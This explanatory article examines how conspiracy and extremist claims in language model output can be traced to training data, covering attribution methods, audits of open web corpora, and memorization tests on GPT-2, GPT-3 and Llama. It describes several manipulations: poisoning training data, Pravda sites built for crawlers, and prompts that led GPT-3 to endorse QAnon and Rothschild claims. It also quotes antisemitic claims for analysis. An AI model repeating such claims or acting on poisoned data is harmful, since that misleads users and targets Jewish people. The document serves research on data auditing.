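# Tracing the conspiracy claims of language models to their training data

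## What it means to trace a false claim to training data

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its developers set its parameters, the numbers inside it, by training it to predict the text of a very large collection of documents, called the training corpus. Most of that text usually comes from the public web, which includes conspiracy theories, propaganda and extremist writing. Language models sometimes repeat false claims that also circulate there. To find out where such a claim came from, researchers have searched training corpora, estimated the effect of single documents, and trained models with and without chosen texts. Methods that score training documents by how much they contributed to a given output are called training data attribution.

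"Traced" can mean several quite different things, as an old forgery shows. Suppose a user asks a chatbot who runs the world's banks, and the reply contains the sentence "A secret council of Jewish leaders is plotting to rule the world through finance and the press." The claim is false, and it is close to the contents of *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia entry, *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, begins the text's history in 1903, when a Russian newspaper serialized parts of it. Its 24 chapters are presented as the minutes of meetings at which Jewish leaders plan to dominate the world through the economy, the media and religious conflict. In 1921 the London *Times* proved that the unknown forger had copied much of the book from an 1864 French political satire that does not mention Jews. The Nazi party still published at least 23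 editions between 1919 and 1939.

The book is now all over the web. Neo-Nazis, white supremacists and Holocaust deniers circulate it as fact, museums and historians show it as a document of its time, and others quote it to refute it. For example, the Antisemitism Policy Trust's *The Protocols of the Learned Elders of Zion* (2026), a briefing from a British charity, goes through all 24 chapters and quotes from them at length. Around the time of a 2006 exhibition on the book, the museum's historian Daniel Greene estimated that about 500,000 websites discussed it, "about half and half for and against", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *'Protocols of the Elders of Zion widely dispersed'*. His estimate was rough and is now old, but a developer who collects web text in bulk will collect both kinds of site.

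### From web page to answer

Many developers do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, does, so outsiders can follow the whole path from web page to assistant. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then sorted the pages by topic, scored them for quality with a small classifier, discarded those with low scores and put several copies of the best pages into the final mix. Web pages made up 76.1% of that mix, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

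None of these steps checks whether a page is true. The quality classifier learned what good text looks like largely from questions and answers and from chat transcripts. It probably gives incoherent rants low scores, but it could score fluent propaganda as highly as a fluent refutation. Deduplication reduces copies of one edition of the *Protocols* to one or a few documents, but it may keep all of the many differing versions that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *An Antisemitic Conspiracy* mentions. The Olmo team also cut passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words, that recurred across pages, keeping at least one occurrence of each. A long quotation from the *Protocols* might therefore remain on a neo-Nazi site but be removed from the debunking that quoted it, or the other way round.

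Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, comes next. The model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus, which for Olmo 3 meant up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by shorter runs on selected material. The finished parameters do not record which page contributed what. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so when given the opening of an antisemitic tract, it tends to produce more of the same. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example dialogues, comparisons between better and worse replies, and rewards for good answers. This shapes what the model will say or refuse to say, so even if the assistant never mentions a Jewish plot, the base model may still have learned of one.

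A model's answer also depends on text it receives at the time. The company that operates a chatbot gives it a system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Changing only the instructions can change which side of a question a model takes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told the same models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 3,996 Americans, and participants' belief in the theory moved in the direction the models argued.

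Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they look up web pages or posts while answering instead of recalling what they learned in training. A claim retrieved this way need not appear in any training document. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published one newly written page on each of 56 topics with little coverage and questioned three web-searching chatbots about them. Their pages turned up in 31% of the answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, note that Amazon opened an inquiry in 2020 after its voice assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading online sources. They classify the incident as a failure of source selection.

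Finally, a false claim can come from the user's own wording, since a leading question can supply the claim that the answer repeats. Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021), in *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, guarded against this when they tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by giving it the opening "The Earth is" instead of "Flat Earth is".

Someone with access to a model's internals can sometimes tell whether it recalled a claim from training or took it from text it was given. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers on the numbers that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters compute while answering. The best classifier distinguished the two sources with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A user who sees only the chatbot's reply cannot use this method.

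### Presence, absorption and dependence

Suppose the model produced the sentence about the secret council from memory, with no web page in its context and no prompting from anyone. Three questions remain, which people often confuse.

The question of presence is whether the claim appears in the corpus. If the corpus is open, meaning that outsiders can read it, anyone who can search it can answer this for a given wording. Any large sample of the web almost certainly contains the claims made in the *Protocols*. Finding a claim there is a weak result, because billions of pages will contain many false claims along with their denials, and a page can be in the corpus without noticeably affecting the model.

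Absorption refers to what a model can do after training. A model that can finish a sentence from the *Protocols* word for word has absorbed that wording. Finding out whether it presents the plot as real takes a separate test, and neither test identifies the training pages responsible.

*Would the model still produce the claim if those documents had been absent from training?* Here the answer depends on a counterfactual, a comparison between the actual model and one whose developers left the documents out, so the question is one of dependence. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a single training text $x$:

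$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)]$$

$S$ is a random portion of the corpus, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. The formula subtracts the average score of models trained without $x$ from the average score of models trained with it. To apply this to a false claim, one replaces $M$ with the rate at which the model affirms the claim when asked, and $x$ with the whole group of suspected documents. Zhang and colleagues take a step toward this with a related measure of how much one training text affects the prediction of a different text.

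Dependence is the strongest sense of "traced" because the comparison removes everything the model would have learned anyway, which neither a match in the corpus nor a successful recitation can do. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on the memorization of private data, explains that both groups of models train on the same kind of data, so whatever the remaining documents teach about $x$ cancels out. A single pair of models gives a noisy answer because two training runs differ by chance.

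Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed that a model can complete a passage word for word even when that exact passage is not in its training data. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half, deleted every exact occurrence from the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments remained in the corpus, and some passages followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the text. When they also deleted partial matches before training, the model completed only about 1% of the passages.

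The result depends on which texts one removes. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing one copy of a text that occurs in many documents has little effect on the model's predictions of that text. By that measure, hardly any single website "caused" a model to know the *Protocols*. Removing every copy of the book might have a larger effect, but it might still do little to the sentence about the secret council, because the myth is older than the book. Greene, who curated the exhibition, makes this point on behalf of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, and the Antisemitism Policy Trust lists Jewish control of governments, media and finance among the ideas that were already in circulation. A model trained without the *Protocols* could therefore have learned the myth from other texts.

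The other obstacle is the computation needed to train many models. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each dataset they studied, which was feasible because each model had only about 112 million parameters and trained on a quarter of about two million documents. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 just once took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 graphics processors.

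### Which documents carry the claim

To remove "the documents that carry the claim", an investigator must first identify them, which requires distinguishing a claim from a narrative. A claim is one checkable statement, such as the false statement that Jews control the press. A narrative is the wider story that many differently worded claims support, in this case that Jews secretly plan to rule the world. A model can reproduce one without the other. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the posts and found that some answers left out the inflated number but still mentioned arson arrests, so a search for "183" in those answers would have missed the narrative.

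A text affirms a claim when it presents the claim as true, and mentions it when it reports, quotes or debunks it. The same distinction applies to a model's answers. Levy and colleagues counted "The Earth is flat" as affirming the theory, but did not count a sentence that named the flat Earth as a conspiracy theory. Sorting billions of pages this way requires software, which sometimes misclassifies them. In the tests in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), language models mistook rebuttals of hate speech for hate speech in 20% of cases, and rebuttals of misinformation for misinformation in 23%. Any automatic count of pages that promote the *Protocols* could likewise include pages that debunk them.

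The line between reporting a false claim and asserting it can blur, even for a careful reader. The charity's briefing introduces most of its chapter summaries with phrases such as "this protocol claims", but its summary of chapter 15 includes the words "Jews will come to power through global coup d'etat" without any such phrase. Anyone with the page in front of them will see that the charity is not endorsing the claim. A model in pretraining, however, learns from long runs of tokens, in which the disavowal may be paragraphs away from the claim.

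A document supports a model's claim if it states that claim, and influences it if removing the document from the training data would make the model less likely to give that answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls these relations corroborative and contributive. Support depends only on the text of the document and the claim, whereas influence depends on the particular model and how it was trained. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) found that, for an 8-billion-parameter model, a classic keyword search was better than the paper's influence method at finding passages that state a fact, but those passages were not always the ones that most affected the model's answer. Some influential passages only reinforced common names or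 types of relation. The passages that stated a fact and those that influenced the answer overlapped more as models and their training grew.

A document can also influence a model's statement without supporting it. *ContextCite* (2024), which deals with text supplied in the prompt, gives the example of a model that misreads a passage and so makes a statement that no source supports. A debunking of the *Protocols* could have the same effect in training if the model learned the alleged plot from it but not the refutation.

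### Memorized, generalized or hallucinated

How an investigator should proceed depends on how the model's sentence relates to the corpus. On this basis, Levy and colleagues classify output as memorized, generalized or hallucinated.

A conspiracy theory in a model's output counts as *memorized* if the training data contains an exact match. Tracing it starts with a text search, which is easy if the corpus is open. But a famous line from the *Protocols* will match text on propaganda sites, in archives and in debunkings, and an exact match alone is not enough to choose among these sources. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the term "memorized" could be reserved for cases where a source both matches the output exactly and strongly influenced it.

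*Generalized* output has no exact match in the data but follows the same ideas as texts that are there. The sentence about the secret council probably belongs in this category. A search for its wording may return nothing, or may return pages that only happen to resemble it. The investigator therefore has to ask what the model would produce if a whole group of documents were removed, such as the *Protocols* or every page that affirms a Jewish plot. Possibly no single document matters, and thousands of pages each contributed a little to the sentence.

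In the *hallucinated* class, the output is false and does not follow any existing theory about its subject. If the model added that the council has 37 members and meets in Lisbon, no document would support the claim. Researchers can still look for the material behind the invention, such as texts that give secret societies a headcount and a meeting place.

Real output mixes these types. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918 and prompted with the period phrase for "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model produced a stock figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one adopted the tone of a demographic study and made up its statistics, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one place and, three lines away, 82,000 in the whole province. The hostility came from the corpus as a whole. A neutral prompt about news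 from Warsaw produced a birth notice. Levy and colleagues concede that sorting outputs into the three classes is hard. They had no access to GPT-2's training data, and they treat memorized and generalized output as one class.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Researchers can check for presence with corpus audits, which measure how much conspiracy or extremist text a corpus contains, or by searching the corpus for passages that match a particular answer. They can check for absorption with recitation tests, in which they prompt a model to continue a known text. Several methods, of unequal strength, address dependence. Influence estimates use an existing model to approximate what removing a document from its training data would have changed, so their reliability depends on the approximation. Comparisons between models trained on different text use real differences in training, though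 the models may differ in other ways too. Researchers can also add a known dose of false documents, meaning a set number or share of the training text, to test whether they are enough to produce a claim, or remove documents to test whether the claim persists without them.

Audits of deployed chatbots start with the output. They can establish that a product affirmed an antisemitic claim on a given day, but they leave all three questions about the training data open unless the auditor can also rule out the system prompt, retrieval and the wording of the question as causes.

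## How much conspiracy and extremist text open training corpora contain

Corpus audits check for a whole class of text instead of a single claim. Researchers run a detector over an open corpus, or a random sample of it, and report the share of documents the detector flags. The detector may be a list of words, a small classifier or a large language model with written instructions. Published rates vary from more than 6% of web pages to about 0.05%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

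### Early audits of C4 and Common Crawl

Google built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, by filtering the English pages in Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The corpus has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. Google published the scripts but not the corpus, so Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, put a copy online with a search tool. They mainly studied which websites the text came from and what the filters had removed, and did not count hateful or conspiratorial pages.

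In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate speech detectors on 1% of the files in a late-2020 snapshot of Common Crawl, about 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. The first, a list of hateful words and phrases, flagged the 6.38% of pages with at least three matches. Delimit, a neural classifier trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24%, and HateSonar, an older kind of statistical classifier, flagged 4.02%.

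The totals are close, but the detectors picked out different pages. The word list caught racial slurs. HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories, while many of Delimit's pages were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano checked only a sample of the flagged pages and give no error rates. The threshold also matters a great deal, since the word list flags 17.78% of pages when it requires one match instead of three. These percentages are rough measures of hostile language, and much of that language involves no conspiracy theory.

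In 2023 The Washington Post analyzed the websites in the C4 corpus. Two of its journalists explain in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources* that they obtained a list of all 15.7 million domains in the corpus from the Allen Institute and ranked them by number of tokens. According to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*, the Russian propaganda outlet RT and the hard-right American site Breitbart were both in the top 200. Stormfront, a white supremacist site, ranked 27,505th, and the message board 4chan ranked far lower.

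Even at rank 27,505, Stormfront may have contributed a good deal of text to C4. Simon Willison (2023), a software developer, found his own blog in 106,649th place with 189,767 tokens, so Stormfront must have contributed more than that. It cannot have contributed more than about 5.7 million tokens, because 27,504 other sites each supplied at least as much and the whole corpus has 156 billion. That upper limit is less than 0.004% of C4.

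Counting conspiracy websites can miss the theories that people post on personal blogs and in the comments of ordinary sites. Word counts can overstate the amount of extremist text. The Post's journalists found 72,000 mentions of "swastika" in C4, which could come from history lessons and pages about Hindu art as well as from Nazi propaganda.

### Pages that promote and pages that discuss

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to separate pages that promote something harmful, which they called "toxic", from pages that only report or analyze it, which they called "topical". They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus. One of their five categories, ideological harm, covers health disinformation, political radicalization and pseudoscience.

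GPT-4o labeled 0.2% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic in this category, 0.5% of those in C4 and 0.6% of those in FineWeb. Topical pages were more than three times as common in each corpus, at 0.7%, 1.6% and 2.1%. For hate and violence, the toxic rate in Common Crawl was also 0.2%, at most a twentieth of the rate Luccioni and Viviano reported for hate speech. The two teams sampled Common Crawl separately, but much of the gap probably comes from what they counted. A news report that quotes a racist speech can match a word list, while GPT-4o had instructions to label such a report topical.

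GPT-4o also made mistakes when tested on 491 pages that two experts had labeled. It was right 80% of the time when it called a page ideologically toxic, but it found only 57% of the pages that the experts had put in that class. The test set deliberately included a high share of harmful pages, so the model's labels may be less reliable on an ordinary sample of the web.

Mendu and colleagues give no separate figure for conspiracy theories. No known audit counts conspiracy claims as a separate category, and the share of pages in any open corpus that affirm a Jewish plot, for example, is unknown.

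Conspiracy text is hard to count, as a search for one claim shows. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built search indexes for several corpora and looked up "vaccines cause autism" in a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value. Their software scored pages by how often the search words appeared, giving rarer words more weight. A parenting site that denies the link scored 25.44, and a site that promotes it scored 25.31. Another result was headlined "Japanese Data Show Vaccines Cause Autism". The results also included a page from the conspiracy site Infowars, but it was an Associated Press report about a court case. The search covered three of the corpus's 95 parts, and the paper gives examples but no prevalence estimate.

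### Extremist text in Dolma

*Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) gives the most detailed count of extremist text. It uses a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens that the Allen Institute compiled for its earlier Olmo models. Four language models each labeled every document in the sample as meeting or not meeting a definition of extremism.

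Nikolaev and Mattheis used three definitions of extremism. The British government defines it as the promotion of an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights or overturn liberal democracy. The researcher J.M. Berger defines it as the belief that one's own group can succeed or survive only through hostile action against another group. The terrorism researcher Alex Schmid lists many traits, including fanaticism, intolerance and a readiness to use political violence. Each of the four models applied each definition separately and then all three at once. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then rechecked everything the four had flagged. In each cell below, the first number is the count of flagged documents, and the second is how many of them GPT-4o mini confirmed.

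| Model | British government | Schmid | Berger | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 587 / 225 | 1,058 / 241 | 1,356 / 286 | 1,262 / 280 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 519 / 221 | 680 / 233 | 373 / 189 | 986 / 274 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 315 / 195 | 329 / 193 | 367 / 208 | 526 / 241 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 / 150 | 205 / 157 | 301 / 176 | 390 / 217 |

Before the recheck, the counts vary sevenfold, from 195 to 1,356, depending on the model and definition. Llama flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than under all three together, which makes no sense, and Nikolaev and Mattheis discount its results. After the recheck, the counts differ by less than a factor of two, but some of that agreement is artificial because one model made the final decision for every combination of model and definition.

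Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 confirmed documents from Gemma's results, ten for each definition. She classified ten as extremist, of which nine were right-wing, including two that called for violence, and one was left-wing. Six more were hate speech without an extremist narrative. The other 14 included four news articles and four political texts from outside Europe and North America that she could not judge without more context. The definition affected the kind of text found. Of the ten documents found with the British definition, five were extremist and none were only hate speech, while the ten found with Berger's included two extremist documents and four that were only hate speech.

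Roughly half of the documents she read were therefore extremist or hateful. Applied to the 200 or so confirmed documents, that gives about 100 in the sample. Dolma has about 5 billion documents, leaving out computer code, so the estimate for the whole corpus is:

$$\frac{100}{200{,}000} = \frac{1}{2{,}000} \qquad\qquad \frac{5{,}000{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000} = 2{,}500{,}000$$

Nikolaev and Mattheis write of "hundreds of thousands" of documents because they allow that their count may be ten times too high, in which case the true number would be 250,000.

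They call the result a lower bound because they never rechecked the documents that the models rejected. Extremist texts are so rare in the corpus that someone would have to read thousands of rejected pages to find the few that the models missed. The tenfold allowance covers the opposite error, counting texts that do not belong. Sampling error is a smaller problem than they suggest, since it would seldom change a count of 100 by more than about 20%. One reader's judgment of 30 texts and the decision to include hate speech both matter more. Without hate speech, about a third of the confirmed documents would count instead of half.

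None of the 30 texts was jihadist propaganda. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may have removed such material before anyone could crawl it, because government and company lists of banned terrorist organizations consist largely of jihadist groups. They also suggest that it may be rare on the sites that Dolma draws on. Dolma is an English corpus, so it would lack propaganda in Arabic in any case. The sample is also very small. If one in ten of Dolma's extremist texts were jihadist, a random draw of ten extremist texts would still contain none about a third of the time.

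### What the usual filters let through

The Common Crawl pages in these audits were unfiltered, but the developers of C4, FineWeb and Dolma filtered the raw text. The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any page that contains a forbidden word. C4's list came from a project to keep obscene words out of a search engine's autocompletions. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this step and found that it had removed 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens, more than a fifth of the text. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% were in groups made up mainly of sexual pages, and other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in the English associated with white Americans. Stormfront remained in the corpus. A blocklist can remove a history lesson because it quotes a slur,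 and it can miss conspiracy text that contains no forbidden words, such as a politely worded tract about Jewish bankers.

Quality filters score pages by how they are written. A common version trains a language model on text such as Wikipedia and measures how badly it predicts each new page (the page's perplexity). Luccioni and Viviano sorted their sample into three equal groups by perplexity. Pages with at least ten sexual terms made up 1.98% of the worst group and only 0.08% of the best, so the filter worked well against pornography. It had little effect on hate speech, as measured by two detectors. HateSonar flagged 5.09% of the worst group and 3.47% of the best, and Delimit flagged slightly more of the best group than of the worst.

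Filtering can raise the share of ideological material, as it seems to have done in C4 and FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues found that Common Crawl contains many shopping pages, which quality filters tend to remove. News, health and political pages then make up more of the remaining text, and people both promote and debunk conspiracy theories on those pages.

Deduplication can leave many differing versions of the *Protocols* in a corpus, and it is even less effective at removing a myth that people retell in their own words.

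Another option is to block whole websites. Nikolaev and Mattheis looked up the sources of the texts that Mattheis had classified as extremist or hateful, and every one came from a different domain. Some were openly white nationalist blogs, but most of these had only one document in the sample. Others were sites few people would think to block, such as a satirical encyclopedia and an archive of email newsletters. One text came from an investigative archive of chats leaked from extremist groups on Discord. Readers of that site know why the chats are there, but a crawler may copy little more than the chats.

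Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that domain statistics have limited value for screening. Their sample is too small to settle the matter, since each document represents about 25,000 in Dolma. A blog with one document in the sample could have thousands more in the corpus or almost none. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organized harassment, had five documents in the sample, and they think at least some domains should have been blocked.

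### Why conspiracy theories are harder to detect than slurs

A list of slurs can miss conspiracy theories, because people can make claims about who secretly controls what entirely in ordinary words. One of the Dolma texts that Mattheis classified as right-wing extremist is a comment about a terrorist attack in Norway. The commenter warns that people in high places plan to enslave Americans in a "New World Order" and calls for the overthrow of the government, but uses no slurs or obscenities.

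Antisemitic writers often deliberately use coded language, blaming the Rothschilds, George Soros or "high finance" without using the word "Jews". Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, tested how well Perspective API, a widely used Google service that scores text for toxicity, detects such language. They ran it on 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter that their team had labeled by hand. On a scale from 0 to 1 for attacks on people's identity, openly antisemitic posts had a median score of 0.83 and coded ones 0.53. When they replaced words for Jews with codes such as "globalist" in 89 openly antisemitic posts, the scores fell substantially.

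Posts that criticized antisemitism received the highest scores on almost every scale. In one pair of sentences on a similar topic, the critical sentence scored above 0.9 for identity attack and the antisemitic one scored below 0.2. A developer who filtered a corpus by these scores could therefore remove criticism of antisemitism while keeping antisemitic text. Adding codes such as "Soros" or "Wall Street" to a blocklist would not solve the problem, because pages that mention them are usually not antisemitic. Mihaljević and Steffen note that one code is typically not enough to classify a text.

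Large language models do better because they can consider the whole passage. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) reports that models with at least 70 billion parameters detect antisemitic posts with an F1 score of around 80%. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are correct with the share of relevant posts found, and a perfect score is 100%. For *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026), students picked three to five keywords from each of a set of fact-checking articles, and GPT-4o mini then sorted the posts that contained them. It reached an F1 of 90% on 150 expert-labeled posts. The keyword search finds only theories that someone has already fact-checked, and only in posts that use the chosen keywords.

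Good scores on a test set are also less reassuring when the target is rare. If one page in 2,000 is extremist, a classifier that wrongly flags just 1% of the other pages will produce about 20 false alarms for every extremist page it finds. Across 5 billion documents, that is about 50 million false alarms.

### From presence to output

Even an exact count of such pages would not give the rate at which a model repeats them. Dodge and colleagues tried to connect a bias in C4 with a bias in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on one that Google had trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that each made it choose between people of two ethnicities, for example by asking which of two women was a bad driver. Its choices tended to favor Jewish people and disfavor Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs containing "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab".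 Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that one bias caused the other. C4 also contains text from Stormfront, and an average over millions of paragraphs does not show how the model would answer a question about a Jewish plot.

The wording of the prompt also makes a large difference. Mendu and colleagues gave six base models the openings of passages from web pages and had GPT-4o judge the results. For ideological harm, 1.8% of the texts with harmless openings became toxic, compared with 60.5% of those with openings that were already toxic. GPT-4o judged each opening together with its continuation, which inflates the second figure.

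## What models can recite from fringe sources

Researchers use the completion test to find out whether a model has absorbed a particular text. They give the model the opening of the text and check whether it continues the text word for word. The test works even when the developer keeps the training data secret.

### How the completion test works

In the strict version that Liu and colleagues use, the researcher splits a 50-token passage in half, gives the model the first half, and has it pick the most probable token at each step. The passage counts as completed only if all 25 remaining tokens match. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate a probability instead. For an opening $p$ and a true continuation of 50 tokens $s_1, \dots, s_{50}$, it is

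$$P(s \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(s_t \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, given everything before it. The product shrinks quickly, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would write the whole continuation only about once in 200 tries. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized if the probability of the whole continuation is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Models seldom predict prose that well unless they have memorized it.

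Researchers run the test on base models because a chatbot replies to a text instead of continuing it. If a chatbot receives the first sentence of a propaganda article, it may respond with a summary, a rebuttal or a question about what the user wants. Researchers can't tell from any of these replies whether the underlying model could have finished the article.

If a model completes a long and distinctive passage, it almost certainly trained on that passage or a near-duplicate. But text with a predictable layout can produce a false match. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open Swiss models, reports that tables, recipe lists and contents pages scored highly for memorization because the models had learned the template.

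Models cannot recite most of the texts they are trained on, but repetition makes recitation much more likely. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models on 83 billion tokens that included book extracts repeated between 1 and 128 times, with 500 extracts at each repetition count. Given the first 50 tokens of an extract, even their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, could not recite the next 50 if the extract appeared fewer than eight times in training. The same model recited 8,000 tokens perfectly for 46 of the 500 extracts repeated 32 times, and for 248 of the 500 repeated 128 times.

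These numbers do not carry over directly to commercial models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and found that models memorized them less well from the larger corpus. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a text. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them.

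Results also vary by book. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had memorized little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from the first few words of its opening chapter.

### Conspiracy theories in GPT-2

Levy and colleagues appear to have been the first to measure how often a language model produces conspiracy theories from memory. They gave GPT-2 short, neutral openings and had people judge its output, because they were not looking for any particular text.

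The researchers collected 257 Wikipedia pages on conspiracy topics and asked ten online workers about each. They kept the 17 topics for which at least six workers had heard of a conspiracy theory. At each setting, GPT-2 wrote 20 continuations of 50 tokens for each topic, or 340 in total. Seven workers compared each continuation with a description of the known theories. If at least five said it affirmed one, the researchers checked it themselves.

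Levy and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the texts from the largest version they tested, with 762 million parameters, affirmed a conspiracy theory. The share was about half that for the 345-million-parameter version and a little over 1%, or about four texts in 340, for the smallest, with 117 million. They conclude that larger models retain more of their training data. Some of the difference may arise because small models often write text too muddled to affirm anything.

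The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model pick less probable words more often as it rises. The share of conspiracy theories generally rose as the temperature fell from 1 to 0.25, then dropped slightly when the model always picked the most probable word. A theory that appears more often at lower temperatures must be among the model's more probable continuations. On this basis, the theories GPT-2 had learned most deeply concerned UFOs, 9/11, the Holocaust, the flat Earth, the Illuminati and the moon landing. Its continuations of "The Holocaust is" included outright denial. The list is only a rough guide because it is based on 20 texts per topic at each setting.

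In another experiment, GPT-2 completed the sentence "The conspiracy theory is that" 5,000 times at each of three temperatures, and the researchers compared the results with the first page of a Google search. The theories that were most predictable to the model tended to resemble the search results most closely, although the relationship was much weaker at the highest temperature. GPT-2 was therefore probably repeating ideas already in circulation, but because Google's index is not its training corpus, a match does not show which pages it learned from.

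A model can also learn a theory in detail without affirming it. A few months earlier, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) had reported tests of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, on QAnon, the theory that Donald Trump is fighting a secret cabal of satanic elites. GPT-3 described QAnon's claims accurately and added that there was no evidence that its anonymous author was a military intelligence official. McGuffie and Newhouse then put three sample questions with conspiratorial answers at the start of the prompt. This time GPT-3 answered that the author was a military intelligence official and that the Rothschilds were trying to start a third world war. The details came from training in both cases, but the prompt determined whether the model endorsed them.

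### Russian propaganda in Common Crawl

The best-known use of the completion test on propaganda is *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The lab searched Common Crawl for pages from known influence operations, then gave the opening sentences of articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, one of the few very large base models that outsiders can use.

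The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that produce no original content and republish posts in bulk from Russian state media, official websites and Telegram channels. By November 2026, it had published more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026). Many researchers believe that its articles are meant for crawlers more than for people. Its English-language site has a sitemap, a list of pages that makes it easy for crawlers to copy the site in bulk. DFRLab found only 37 Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English a year later.

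The audit shows that the Pravda network's articles are present in training data, but it is not known whether any model has memorized them. DFRLab could not test Llama 3.1 for this because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab still expects that the articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", and it cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents compromised a model.

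Pravda also supplies far fewer pages than Russia's official outlets do. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counts 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media in FineWeb, about 200 times DFRLab's figure for Pravda. It counts an article again each time a new crawl captured it, so the number of distinct articles is lower. Even so, FineWeb would expose a model to many of the Kremlin's claims without Pravda, which mostly copies them from elsewhere.

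DFRLab tested Llama with a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that promoted the false story of American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine. Given the opening, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word, which is good evidence that the text was in its training data in some form.

DFRLab attributes the result to repetition, because Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. But Meta's filtering would have reduced captures of a single web address to one copy. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta kept only the latest version of the page at each address, then removed near-duplicate documents from the whole dataset. It also deleted lines that occurred more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Other websites may have carried the article too, in pages different enough to survive these steps, but nobody outside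 Meta can check.

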